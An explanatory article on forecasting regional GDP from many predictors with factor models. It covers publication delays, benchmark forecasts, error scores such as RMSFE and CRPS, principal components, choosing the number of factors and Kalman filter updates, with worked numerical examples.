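# Forecasting regional GDP from many predictors with factor models, and how such forecasts are evaluated

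## What is regional GDP forecasting, and why is it hard?

Regional gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services produced in a state, province or other area smaller than a country. Regional GDP forecasting means estimating that value before the statistical office publishes it. The estimate is often for a future period, but regional accounts appear so late that it may also be for a year that has already ended. Regional governments use these forecasts to plan budgets and to judge where their economy is in the business cycle.

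Many studies forecast gross value added (GVA) instead of GDP. GVA is the value of what an area's producers make, minus the value of the goods and services they use up in making it. GDP is GVA plus taxes on products, such as value added tax, minus subsidies on products. The two usually grow at similar rates, and forecasters use the same methods for both.

*Economy at regional level* (2025), by the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, explains that regional accounts record output where people work and income where they live. Many residents of Trier in western Germany work across the border in Luxembourg, so their work adds to Luxembourg's GDP while their wages count as income in Trier. Household income in Trier is therefore an unreliable indicator of its output. Forecasters nearly always forecast real growth, which is growth adjusted for price changes. In Eurostat's example, GDP rises from €100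 billion to €110 billion while prices rise 8%, so nominal growth is 10% but real growth is only 1.85%.

The forecast horizon, written *h*, is the distance from the current period to the target period. In *Regional economic forecasting*, a survey of the field, Lehmann and Wohlrabe (2014) call horizons of up to one year short-term, up to three years medium-term, and longer ones long-term. A nowcast estimates the current period, so its horizon is zero. A backcast estimates a past period that the statistical office has not yet published, so its horizon is negative. Backcasts cover a wait of a few weeks for national data, but can cover a whole year for a European region.

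### Why a national forecast is a poor substitute

National GDP forecasts are plentiful, but they can be inaccurate for individual regions, whose growth may differ from the country's. Lehmann and Wohlrabe (2013), in *Forecasting GDP at the regional level with many predictors*, illustrate this with the recession year 2009. German real GDP fell by 4.7% that year, while it fell by 5.6% in North Rhine-Westphalia, an industrial state that depends on exports, and by 0.5% in Berlin, where services dominate.

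Even a perfect national forecast, applied to both states, would have been off by 0.9 percentage points for North Rhine-Westphalia and 4.2 for Berlin, because the states' economies differ in structure.

Gaps like the one in 2009 also appear in more recent years. In 2024 the Bulgarian region of Yuzhen Tsentralen grew by 11.6% while Yugoiztochen, also in Bulgaria, shrank by 12.7%, according to The Brussels Times' *Most EU regions saw GDP growth in 2024* (2026). Bulgaria as a whole grew by 3.4%, according to the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI) in *Bulgaria's Yuzhen Tsentralen Region Tops EU for Economic Growth in 2024*. In the United States, growth in the second quarter of 2026 ranged from 4.0% in New York to −2.3% in West Virginia, according to BEA's *GDP by State* (2026).

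These are extremes. National growth is roughly an average of regional growth rates weighted by size, so it will be much closer to the growth rate of a large or typical region. Some of the extremes may also have little to do with local business conditions. Eurostat warns that multinationals can distort a region's measured activity, for instance when they hold their patents there. Still, 64 EU regions shrank in 2024 while 169 grew, so no single growth rate could have had the right sign for all of them.

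### Annual figures, published late

The EU compares its regions mostly at NUTS level 2, a layer of mid-sized areas such as Spain's autonomous communities. The official accounts contain one output figure a year for each area. *Nowcasting economic activity in European regions using a mixed-frequency dynamic factor model* (Barbaglia, Frattarolo and colleagues, 2024) describes the publication delay as two years, but Eurostat published the 2021 figures on 20 February 2023, less than 14 months after the year ended. It published the 2024 figures in February 2026, after a similar wait.

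In December 2016, the newest regional GDP figure available to a forecaster was two years old, for 2014, because the 2015 figure was still a couple of months away. To know how a region was doing, the forecaster had to estimate GDP for both 2015 (a backcast) and 2016 (a nowcast), and a forecast for 2017 reached three years past the last known value. Barbaglia and colleagues build their exercise around this situation, with regional data to 2014 and national data to the end of 2016.

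Some countries publish their own regional figures sooner. Spain's statistical office used to publish regional GDP in December of the following year but now does so in September. It released the 2024 figures on 30 September 2025, nine months after the year ended (INE, 2025). Denmark takes about 12 months, according to Statistics Denmark's *Timeliness and punctuality*. The first figures are provisional in both countries. Denmark publishes its final regional accounts after three years, and according to the methodological notes in Eurostat (2025), Spain's figures can take up to three years to become final.

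For whole countries the wait is far shorter. Eurostat issues its first estimates of EU and euro-area GDP about 30 days after each quarter, as Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.3% in both the euro area and the EU* (2026) sets out. The EU built part of this gap into its rules. Eurostat's *European system of accounts ESA 2010 Transmission programme of data* (2014) gave national offices two months to deliver quarterly national accounts, and 12 or 24 months, depending on the item, to deliver the annual tables for NUTS 2 regions. (The EU amended the underlying regulation in 2023.)

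GDP data are much more frequent and timely for US states than for European regions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency behind the national accounts, publishes GDP for every state each quarter. Starting with the fourth quarter of 2025, it began releasing state figures sooner, on the same day as the third estimate of national GDP (BEA, 2026). Figures for the second quarter of 2026 appeared on 30 September, three months after the quarter ended, and the next release is due on 23 December. A forecaster of state GDP thus gets four observations a year with a delay of about one quarter, compared with one observation a year and a delay of more than four quarters for a European region.

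The shortage of observations is a bigger problem than the delay because it will outlast a forecaster's working life. The EU series that Barbaglia and colleagues use start in 2001. After they allow for lags, about 20 observations per region remain, and each annual release adds one more. German states have the same problem because their official GDP figures are only annual. Studies using quarterly German data rely on figures that research institutes and one state office estimated from the annual totals, which introduces other complications.

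### More predictors than quarters

Indicators, meanwhile, are plentiful. Lehmann and Wohlrabe collected 361 for their study of Saxony, Baden-Württemberg and Eastern Germany: 94 national macroeconomic series such as industrial production and new orders, 74 from surveys of firms, consumers and experts, 31 financial series, 32 from abroad, 114 from the three regions themselves, and a few on prices and wages. Most are monthly, and the survey results come out as soon as the month ends. Without the series for the other two regions, 285 remain for Saxony. They estimated the models on only 28 quarters at a time, with the first window running from the start of 1996 to the end of 2002.

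The natural thing to try is a regression of output growth $y_t$ on all $k$ indicators at once:

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta_1 x_{1t} + \beta_2 x_{2t} + \dots + \beta_k x_{kt} + \varepsilon_t$$

Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. With 28 quarters and 285 indicators, there are 28 equations and 286 unknowns, counting the constant. The least-squares formula, $\hat\beta = (X'X)^{-1}X'y$, requires the inverse of a 286-by-286 matrix whose rank cannot exceed 28, so the inverse does not exist. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the past data perfectly but give different forecasts.

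When there are more indicators than quarters of data, different weights can fit the data equally well but give different forecasts. Suppose we predict output as a weighted sum of orders and employment, with no constant, and have only one quarter of data, in which orders rose by 2, employment by 1 and output by 1. A weight of 0.5 on orders and 0 on employment fits exactly. So does 0 on orders and 1 on employment, and so does 0.25 on orders and 0.5 on employment. If orders rise by 2 next quarter and employment falls by 1, these weights give forecasts for output of 1, −1 and 0, and nothing in the data favours one over another.

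Dropping indicators until there are fewer than 28 makes the regression computable, but hardly good. If the observations are independent and the indicators normally distributed, the expected squared error of a forecast from $T$ observations and $k$ indicators is

$$E(e^2) = \sigma^2\,\frac{(T+1)(T-2)}{T\,(T-k-2)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical error of someone who knew the true coefficients. With $T = 28$, the root of this expression is 1.04σ for one indicator, 1.30σ for ten and 2.12σ for twenty. At 26 indicators the expected squared error becomes infinite. With 20 annual observations that happens at 18.

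More indicators also carry more information, so σ shrinks as $k$ grows. To forecast as accurately as a single indicator, a set of ten has to reduce σ by about a fifth, and a set of twenty by about half. These numbers are only a guide, because economic series are neither independent over time nor exactly normal. Forecasters with short series are so reluctant to add variables because σ may not shrink enough.

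One response is to run a separate small regression for each indicator and average the forecasts. Factor models instead condense the indicators into a few common series, usually by a technique called principal components. The forecasting equation then has two or three coefficients to estimate rather than hundreds, and the discarded detail is, with luck, mostly noise.

### The forecasts to beat

Whether any of this is worth the effort depends on how well a forecaster could do with no indicators at all. The usual benchmark is an autoregression, AR(*p*) for short, which predicts growth from its own past. If the statistical office publishes with a delay of $d$ periods, the newest known value in period $t$ is $y_{t-d}$, and the forecast is

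$$\hat y_{t+h} = \hat\alpha + \hat\beta_1 y_{t-d} + \hat\beta_2 y_{t-d-1} + \dots + \hat\beta_p y_{t-d-p+1}$$

Lehmann and Wohlrabe allow up to four quarterly lags and choose how many to keep using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for each extra coefficient. They estimate a separate equation for each horizon.

A random walk in the growth rate is simpler still, with no coefficients to estimate:

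$$\hat y_{t+h} = y_{t-d}$$

Barbaglia and colleagues use the last published growth rate as a benchmark forecast for their European regions. With a two-year publication delay, the nowcast for 2016 is the growth rate of 2014.

(Some authors apply the random walk to the level of output instead. Since the best guess for the level is then its current value, the growth forecast is zero, or a constant if the model includes a trend. This is a different benchmark with the same name, and it pays to check which one a study means.)

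These rules forecast better than their simplicity suggests in most years, but worse in some. Repeating the last growth rate works tolerably while growth is steady but terribly after a crash. Applied to annual data once the 2009 figure is out, it predicts another fall of 5.6% for North Rhine-Westphalia. A model can therefore do much better than a random walk just by predicting close to average growth after an unusual year, even if its indicators add no useful information. One safeguard is to try several benchmarks. Lehmann and Wohlrabe also ran an AR(1), a random walk and a plain average of past growth, and found similar results. Barbaglia and colleagues found an AR(1) about as accurate as their random walk.

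### Scoring the forecasts

Comparing forecasting models requires forecasts that somebody could have made at the time. In a pseudo-real-time test, researchers step through past dates and give the model data only for the periods that statistical offices had already published by each date. They use today's revised figures, because the figures as first published are usually no longer available.

Once the forecasts exist, the forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, $e_{t+h} = y_{t+h} - \hat y_{t+h}$. The root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) over $N$ forecasts at horizon $h$ is

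$$\text{RMSFE}_h = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e_{n,h}^2}$$

and the relative RMSFE divides the model's figure by the benchmark's:

$$\text{relative RMSFE}_h = \frac{\text{RMSFE}_h^{\,\text{model}}}{\text{RMSFE}_h^{\,\text{benchmark}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate than the benchmark. In the made-up four-quarter example below, the benchmark is a random walk, which forecasts that growth will be the same as in the previous quarter. Growth was 0.4% in the quarter before the example starts.

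| Quarter | Actual growth (%) | Model forecast | Model error | Random-walk forecast | Random-walk error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The model's squared errors are 0.16, 0.04, 0.64 and 0.04. They add up to 0.88, so their mean is 0.22 and its square root is 0.47 percentage points. For the random walk, the squared errors add up to 1.88, the mean is 0.47 and the square root is 0.69 percentage points. The relative RMSFE is 0.47 / 0.69 = 0.68, so the model's typical error was about a third smaller than the random walk's.

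The third quarter alone accounts for almost 75% of the model's total squared error. Squaring gives large misses a lot of weight, so with few forecasts one bad quarter can determine the ranking. The ratio also depends on whether a study calculates it before or after taking the square root. For the same forecasts, the ratio of mean squared errors is 0.47, which sounds like a much bigger improvement than the ratio of their roots.

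RMSFE grades a single number. Some models produce a whole distribution instead, with a probability for every possible growth rate, and the usual score for that is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecast assigns to growth of $x$ or less, and let $y$ be the outcome. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

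where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 0 below the outcome and 1 from there on. The integral adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and those of a perfect forecast that put all its weight on $y$. Lower is better, the units are percentage points of growth, and for a forecast that consists of a single number the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

A narrow distribution gets a better score than a wide one only when it is centred close to the actual outcome. Suppose two normal forecasts are centred on 2% growth, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the other with 1 point. If growth turns out to be 2%, the narrow forecast scores better, at 0.12 against 0.23. If growth is zero, the wide forecast scores better, at 1.45 against 1.72, because it gave more probability to growth that low.

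In their 2014 survey, Lehmann and Wohlrabe knew of no distribution forecasts at the regional level. Barbaglia and colleagues now evaluate the distributions of their nowcasts by dividing the model's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by that of a random walk, so values below 1 favour the model. They weight each region by its share of gross value added (GVA), so a country can score well even if the nowcasts for its smallest regions are poor.

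## How do principal components reduce hundreds of predictors to a few factors?

When an economy turns down, orders, employment, production and business surveys tend to fall together. Many of the 285 predictors for Saxony therefore contain much of the same information, and a forecaster who could isolate what they share would need only a few series. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell described this shared movement in 1946, as Eickmeier (2007) recounts in *On Economic Forecasting and International Linkages*. Economists built a statistical model of it in 1977 but could estimate the model for only a handful of series. Models with hundreds of series became practical around 2000, when James Stock and Mark Watson proposed estimating them with principal components, a standard calculation that takes a computer almost no time.

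### The static factor model

The static factor model splits each predictor into a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own:

$$x_{it} = \lambda_{i1}F_{1t} + \lambda_{i2}F_{2t} + \dots + \lambda_{ir}F_{rt} + e_{it}$$

Here $x_{it}$ is predictor $i$ in period $t$, $F_{1t}$ to $F_{rt}$ are the $r$ factors, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the loading of predictor $i$ on factor $j$. The remainder $e_{it}$ is noise specific to that predictor, caused for example by a strike in one industry or a change in a survey's sample. The forecaster observes only the $x$'s and has to estimate everything on the right-hand side.

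The loadings determine how closely two predictors move together. If there is only one factor, and the factor and predictors are all scaled to a variance of 1, the correlation between two predictors is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 imply a correlation of 0.45.

That is exactly true only if the noise in one predictor is unrelated to the noise in another, as an *exact* factor model assumes. Economic data rarely satisfy this assumption. Orders and turnover in the car industry, for instance, both reflect developments in that industry that have little to do with the wider economy. Kazanas describes the usual solution, an *approximate* factor model, in *Short term forecasting of Greek GDP growth using Dynamic Factor Models*. This model allows some correlation between the noise terms, provided that it becomes negligible relative to the factors' contribution as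 the number of predictors grows.

"Static" means that only current values of the factors appear in the equation. The model can still capture delayed responses, because a lagged factor can count as a separate factor. If some predictors respond to the business cycle immediately and others a quarter later, the cycle's current value and its value a quarter earlier are two factors.

### From raw series to a forecast

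Forecasters first make the series stationary, meaning that their average and variability do not drift over time. Otherwise, series that grow for decades, as total employment may, would look correlated even if nothing connects them. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, Stock and Watson prepared 215 monthly US series covering 1959 to 1998. They took logarithms of the nonnegative series that were not already rates or percentages, then replaced most series with their monthly changes. They also treated extreme values as missing, since these usually came from coding errors or events such as strikes.

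Next, the forecaster standardizes each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise share prices, which can move 5% in a month, would influence the principal components far more than employment, which might move 0.2%.

The standardized data form a table $X$ with $T$ rows, one per period, and $N$ columns, one per predictor. Their correlation matrix is $R = X'X/T$. An eigenvector of $R$ is a set of weights $v$ that satisfies

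$$Rv = \mu v$$

where the number $\mu$ is its eigenvalue. Scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, and use them to combine the predictors into an index:

$$\hat F_t = v_1x_{1t} + v_2x_{2t} + \dots + v_Nx_{Nt}$$

The variance of this index is the eigenvalue $\mu$. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the index with the most variance that any such weights can produce. This index is the first principal component, and it estimates the first factor. The second component has the most variance of any index uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each standardized predictor has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $N$, and $\mu/N$ is the share of the predictors' total variance that a component explains.

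This procedure avoids the matrix inverse that ruled out ordinary least squares. It needs a complete table, so data sets with missing values require additional tools such as the Kalman filter.

Finally, a regression links future output growth to the factors and to past growth:

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta_1\hat F_{1t} + \dots + \beta_r\hat F_{rt} + \gamma_1y_{t-d} + \dots + \gamma_py_{t-d-p+1} + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

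This is the benchmark autoregression with factors added. With two factors and one lag of growth it has four coefficients.

The regression can use only periods whose outcomes are already known. To forecast US industrial production 12 months ahead from January 1970, Stock and Watson could pair factors with outcomes only up to January 1969, because later 12-month outcomes were not yet available. They then put the factor values for January 1970 into the estimated equation. They repeated the whole procedure every month, including the standardizing.

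### An example with three indicators

Suppose a forecaster has three standardized indicators for a region (orders, employment and a business survey), and each pair has a correlation of 0.6. All the numbers in this example are invented. The correlation matrix is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of $R$ adds up to 2.2, so multiplying $R$ by a column of equal weights gives the same column times 2.2. That column is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.2. The other two eigenvalues are 0.4 each. The first factor explains 2.2/3, or 73%, of the total variance of the three indicators.

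For the squares to add up to 1, each weight has to be $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.577. This quarter orders are 1.0 standard deviations above their mean, employment 0.5 and the survey 1.5. The factor is

$$\hat F = 0.577 \times (1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 1.73$$

If the forecasting regression omits past growth and has an intercept of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.2 on the factor, forecast growth is 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.73 ≈ 0.65%.

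The value 1.73 has no natural unit. A forecaster could just as well use the plain average of the three readings, which is 1.0. Least squares would then give a coefficient of 0.35 instead of 0.2, and the forecast would still be 0.65%. The sign of a factor is also arbitrary, because reversing it reverses the sign of the coefficient and leaves the forecast unchanged.

Unequal correlations produce unequal weights. If employment had a correlation of only 0.3 with the other two indicators, its weight would fall to 0.46, the other two weights would each rise to 0.63, and the factor would explain 61% of the variance.

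### What remains of the theory when periods are few

In the original example, 60% of each indicator's variance comes from the common factor and 40% is noise. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the factor accounts for 82% of the variance of an average of three indicators. That share rises to 94% with ten indicators and 99% with 50.

This averaging underlies the main theoretical result, which Stock and Watson (2002) proved in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*. The estimated factors approach the true ones, apart from their sign, as the number of predictors and the number of periods both grow without limit, and the forecast approaches the one that somebody who knew the true factors and coefficients would make. The result holds even if the noise is correlated over time and weakly correlated across predictors, and if the loadings drift a little, but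 each factor must affect more than a negligible part of the data set.

The proof requires many predictors and many periods because the factors and the loadings are both unknown. One could recover the factors from known loadings by averaging over many predictors, and the loadings from known factors by regression over many periods.

Regional forecasters have many predictors but few time periods. Eickmeier argues that a large number of predictors gives precise factors even over a fairly short time span. But in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, Bai and Ng (2002) guarantee a rate at which the average squared error in the factors shrinks, and that rate depends on the smaller of $N$, the number of predictors, and $T$, the number of periods. With 28 quarters, going from 285 predictors to 1,000 would not improve that guarantee. The correlations used to calculate the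 weights are also imprecise. With 28 independent, normally distributed observations, a true correlation of 0.6 produces sample correlations between 0.29 and 0.80 in 95% of samples. With 20 annual observations, the range is 0.21 to 0.82.

Stock and Watson simulated samples close to this size, with 50 predictors and the correct number of factors. They used two scores, for which 1 is perfect. The first measures how well the estimated factors match the true ones, and the second measures how close the forecast comes to one based on the true factors.

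| Periods | Factors | Match with true factors | Closeness to ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Eickmeier's argument holds up well for two factors but much less well for five. Even the encouraging scores omit the error from estimating coefficients on a short sample, because the ideal forecast in this comparison also uses coefficients estimated from that sample. Under the forecast error formula in the previous section, estimating coefficients from 28 quarters raises the typical error to roughly 1.06σ with two factors and 1.13σ with five.

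The simulated data in the table are also easier than real data, since neither the factors nor the noise persists from one period to the next. In a larger simulation with five factors, 250 predictors and 100 periods, closeness to the ideal forecast fell from 0.96 to 0.80 when each factor retained 90% of its previous value.

### Choosing the number of factors

Every added factor explains more of the predictors' variance, if only by fitting noise. Bai and Ng therefore weigh fit against a penalty. Let $V(k)$ be the average squared noise that remains after extracting $k$ factors. One of their criteria is

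$$IC_{p1}(k) = \ln V(k) + k\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{NT}{N+T}\right)$$

To choose the number of factors, $k$, the forecaster computes an information criterion for every $k$ up to some maximum and keeps the one with the lowest value. For Saxony's 285 predictors and 28 quarters, the penalty is 0.127 per factor, so another factor is worth adding only if it cuts the remaining variance by at least about 12%.

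The Bayesian criterion that selects lags in an autoregression has a penalty based only on the number of periods, $T$. That works when the explanatory variables are observed. Here the forecaster estimates the factors from the same data, and how much noise an unnecessary factor fits depends on both $T$ and the number of predictors, $N$. The penalty has to shrink towards zero as the data set grows, or the criterion may exclude real factors. But if the penalty shrinks as fast as the larger of $1/N$ and $1/T$, the criterion may include spurious ones.

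In Bai and Ng's simulations, the criteria were accurate when the number of predictors $N$ and the number of periods $T$ were both at least 40. With 100 predictors and ten periods, every criterion they tried selected eight factors, the maximum they allowed, whether the true number was one, three or five. Eight factors can leave almost no variance unexplained in ten observations, and the penalty for adding factors is too weak to offset this.

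With twenty periods, about the length of the annual European series, $IC_{p1}$ selected an average of 1.00 factors when there was one, 2.95 when there were three, and 4.24 when there were five. A related criterion, $PC_{p1}$, selected an average of 5.62 when there was only one.

A small change in the penalty can matter a great deal in samples this short. With 25 periods, two true factors and a maximum of ten, Stock and Watson measured closeness to the ideal forecast as 0.90 for $IC_{p2}$ but 0.28 for $IC_{p3}$, which has a smaller penalty and selected too many factors. With five true factors and a maximum of five, $IC_{p3}$ did better, at 0.66 against 0.35, because $IC_{p2}$ selected too few. A forecaster does not know which case applies, but a low maximum, such as three or four, at least limits the damage from selecting too many.

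Another way to choose the number of factors is to look for a gap between the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of real factors grow with the data set and separate from those that reflect noise, which cluster together. Onatski (2010), in *Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues*, used this pattern to build an estimator that works well even when the noise terms are substantially correlated.

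### Why a good summary can be a poor forecaster

None of these calculations use output growth. The principal components capture what makes the predictors move together, which may be unrelated to output.

Suppose a data set contains three interest rates, each pair with a correlation of 0.6, and two series on orders, also with a correlation of 0.6. The interest rates are uncorrelated with the orders. The first factor is an average of the interest rates, with an eigenvalue of 2.2, and explains 44% of the total variance. The second is an average of the orders, with an eigenvalue of 1.6, and explains 32%. If output depends on orders but not on interest rates, a forecaster who keeps only the first factor discards the one that helps predict output. Adding two similar series on orders would raise the eigenvalue of the orders factor to 2.8 and make it the first factor, even with no change in the economy.

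The results were similar for the 215 US series. The table below gives Stock and Watson's results for forecasts of industrial production 12 months ahead, using factors alone. They reported ratios of mean squared errors, so the last column adds the square root, which is the relative RMSFE.

| Factors used | Variance explained by the last one added | Ratio of mean squared errors | Relative RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
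| 1 | 13.7% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The first factor explained the most variance but forecast no better than an autoregression. It mainly reflected output and employment, so it probably repeated much of the information already in past production growth. Nearly all the improvement came from adding the second factor, which reflected interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilization.

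A factor can even be closely related to output and still add nothing to an autoregression. Eickmeier and Ziegler (2006), in *How good are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?*, explain why with a small model. Let growth be $y_t = \lambda F_t + e_t$, and suppose that a fraction $a$ of the factor and a fraction $\rho$ of the noise carry over to the next period. Then

$$y_{t+1} = \rho y_t + \lambda(a-\rho)F_t + \text{new shocks}$$

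The factor drops out of the forecast if output does not load on it ($\lambda = 0$) or if the factor and the noise are equally persistent ($a = \rho$). In the second case, the forecast is the same whether current growth came from the factor or the noise.

Knowing the common factor changes the forecast when the factor and the local component differ in persistence. Take a loading of $\lambda = 1$, factor persistence of $a = 0.7$ and local persistence of $\rho = 0.1$, and suppose growth is 1 point above average. If the extra growth comes entirely from the common factor, the forecast is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 points above average. If it is entirely local and the factor is at zero, the forecast is 0.1 points above average. An autoregression has to give the same forecast in both cases because it uses only the region's own growth.

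Kazanas's model of Greek GDP uses one factor each from real, financial and survey data. The first survey factor explains 32% of the variance in its group, about as much as the real factor explains in its own. Yet only the real factor and its lags have t-statistics above 2, the usual rough threshold for statistical significance. The real factor does better partly because its group of predictors includes GDP itself and its main components.

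Kazanas notes that studies of French and German GDP found that the Bai and Ng criteria can select too few factors, perhaps because they don't use the variable to be forecast. One alternative is to choose the number of factors that gives the smallest error in the GDP regression. Another is to select predictors for their relation to the target before extracting factors, as Jokubaitis, Celov and Leipus do in *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components*. Both methods use GDP to make the choice, but with 20 or 28 observations they can easily select factors or predictors that fit it only by chance.

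### The national record

In an early US study, Stock and Watson tested forecasts for 1970 to 1998. Their most general factor model had a relative RMSFE of 0.75 for industrial production 12 months ahead. It was 0.69 for manufacturing and trade sales, 0.88 for personal income and 0.95 for employment. A rival model with 11 leading indicators, which they had picked partly for their past success, had a relative RMSFE of 0.93 for industrial production.

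These gains are less certain than they look. For industrial production, the ratio of mean squared errors was 0.57 with a standard error of 0.27, so it was less than two standard errors below 1 even after nearly three decades of monthly forecasts. A regression that combined the factor and autoregressive forecasts provided stronger evidence, giving the factor forecast a weight of 0.76 with a standard error of 0.13.

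Later studies often found smaller gains or none. Eickmeier and Ziegler (2008) combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *How successful are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?* Factor models tended to beat small models but did slightly worse than pooled forecasts, which average the forecasts of many models. The 2006 working paper used 45,111 relative RMSFEs from 46 studies. Without outliers, these averaged about 0.98 overall and just under 0.99 for output, so the average gain for output was little more than 1%.

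That average covers comparisons with competing models of very different accuracy. Factor models gained most against random walks, while autoregressions and their close relatives were the hardest small models to beat. The 45,111 results come from only 46 studies, almost a thousand per study on average, and many use the same data, so the evidence is much weaker than the number of results suggests.

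Factor models did better for US output than for euro-area output, where they were on average slightly worse than their rivals, though not significantly. More predictors and more periods both helped, and the models' advantage for output was larger at short horizons. Models estimated on a rolling window, which drops the oldest period whenever it adds a new one, did better than models that kept all past data.

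A more recent test suggests the advantage may not be stable over time. In Rabobank's *Backcasting the US economy with dynamic factor models*, a factor model beat an autoregression for every variable and horizon before the 2008 financial crisis, but for only half of them afterwards. The bank says one possible reason is the short sample after the crisis.

Regional GDP series are often short, which hurts factor models, but they are also published after long delays, which hurts autoregressions. When Lehmann and Wohlrabe began their study of the German states, they knew of research showing that factor models improved forecasts for Germany and the United States, but they knew of none that had tried these models on a region.

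## How do dynamic factor models cope with late, missing and annual data?

Principal components need a value for every predictor in every period, but regional forecasters never have complete data. Typically, business surveys run up to last month, industrial production stops a month or two before that, and regional output may stop two years earlier. Forecasters call this uneven end of the data the ragged edge. Some series also start late, and an annual series in a quarterly data set has no value in three quarters out of four.

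Publication delays can differ a lot even within one small data set. *Tracking the economy at high frequency* (Bajaña-Villagómez, García-Albán and colleagues, 2025) builds an index of economic activity from 17 Ecuadorian series. Registrations of new firms come out after 7 days, vehicle sales after 15, oil production after 45 and GDP after 105. Cutting every series back to the last date they all share would throw away about three months of registrations, the most recent data available.

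A dynamic factor model avoids this by adding an equation for how the factors move over time. The forecaster can then use last quarter's fuller data to help estimate the factors this quarter, when only a few series have been published.

### State-space form

The model has two equations:

$$x_t = \Lambda F_t + e_t$$

$$F_t = A F_{t-1} + u_t$$

The first equation, called the measurement equation, is the static factor model again, with all the predictors stacked in the vector $x_t$, the factors in $F_t$ and the loadings in the matrix $\Lambda$. The second is the state equation, in which the matrix $A$ determines how much of each factor carries over to the next period and $u_t$ contains new shocks. Together, the two equations are called a state-space form, where the "state" is the unobserved part, here the factors.

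The state can include past factors as well as current ones. If the factors depend on their last two values, for example, the state can contain both $F_t$ and $F_{t-1}$. Annual data require seven quarters at once, which the state can hold in the same way.

The noise terms $e_t$ have covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$, and the shocks have covariance matrix $\Sigma_u$. Mosley, Chan and Gibberd (2023) explain in *sparseDFM*, a guide to software for these models, that forecasters generally use an exact factor model, which assumes that the noise is uncorrelated across predictors. For Saxony's 285 predictors, this reduces $\Sigma_e$ from 40,755 variances and covariances to 285 variances. The assumption does less harm than one might expect.

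### One update of the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is a procedure that estimates the state period by period. Each period has two steps. The prediction step uses only the state equation:

$$F_{t|t-1} = A F_{t-1|t-1}, \qquad P_{t|t-1} = A P_{t-1|t-1} A' + \Sigma_u$$

The subscript $t|t-1$ means "for period $t$, given data up to period $t-1$", and $P$ is the variance of the error in the estimated factors. The update step then compares the new data with what the prediction implied. Let $x_t^o$ be the series that agencies have published for period $t$, with $\Lambda^o$ and $\Sigma_e^o$ the matching rows of the loadings and noise variances. Then

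$$K_t = P_{t|t-1}\Lambda^{o\prime}\left(\Lambda^o P_{t|t-1}\Lambda^{o\prime} + \Sigma_e^o\right)^{-1}$$

$$F_{t|t} = F_{t|t-1} + K_t\left(x_t^o - \Lambda^o F_{t|t-1}\right), \qquad P_{t|t} = P_{t|t-1} - K_t\Lambda^o P_{t|t-1}$$

The Kalman gain, the matrix $K_t$, sets how far the estimate moves per unit of difference between a series and its predicted value. The gain is large when the prediction was uncertain and small when the series is noisy.

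This example uses the three invented indicators from the previous section: a survey at 1.5 this quarter, orders at 1.0 and employment at 0.5. The single factor is scaled so that each loading is 1. Each indicator's noise has a variance of 0.4, so about 60% of the indicator's variance is common, as before. The factor keeps 0.7 of its value from one quarter to the next, and its shocks have a variance of 0.3. Last quarter's estimate of the factor was 1.0, with an error variance of 0.2.

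The prediction for this quarter is 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7, and its error variance is 0.49 × 0.2 + 0.3, or about 0.4. Now suppose that the survey comes out first, and orders and employment are still missing. The gain is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5. The survey is 0.8 above its predicted value, so the estimate rises by half of that, to 1.1. Orders and employment play no part, because their rows are absent from $\Lambda^o$. When they arrive, the filter makes further updates:

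| Latest release | Reading | Gain | Estimated factor | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Survey | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Orders | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Employment | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Each release moves the estimate less than an equal surprise would have moved it earlier, because less uncertainty remains. The final row would be the same if the releases came in a different order or if all three were processed at once. Because the result is the same, Mosley and colleagues' software processes series one at a time. When the noise is uncorrelated, this replaces the inversion of a large matrix with ordinary divisions, which is much faster.

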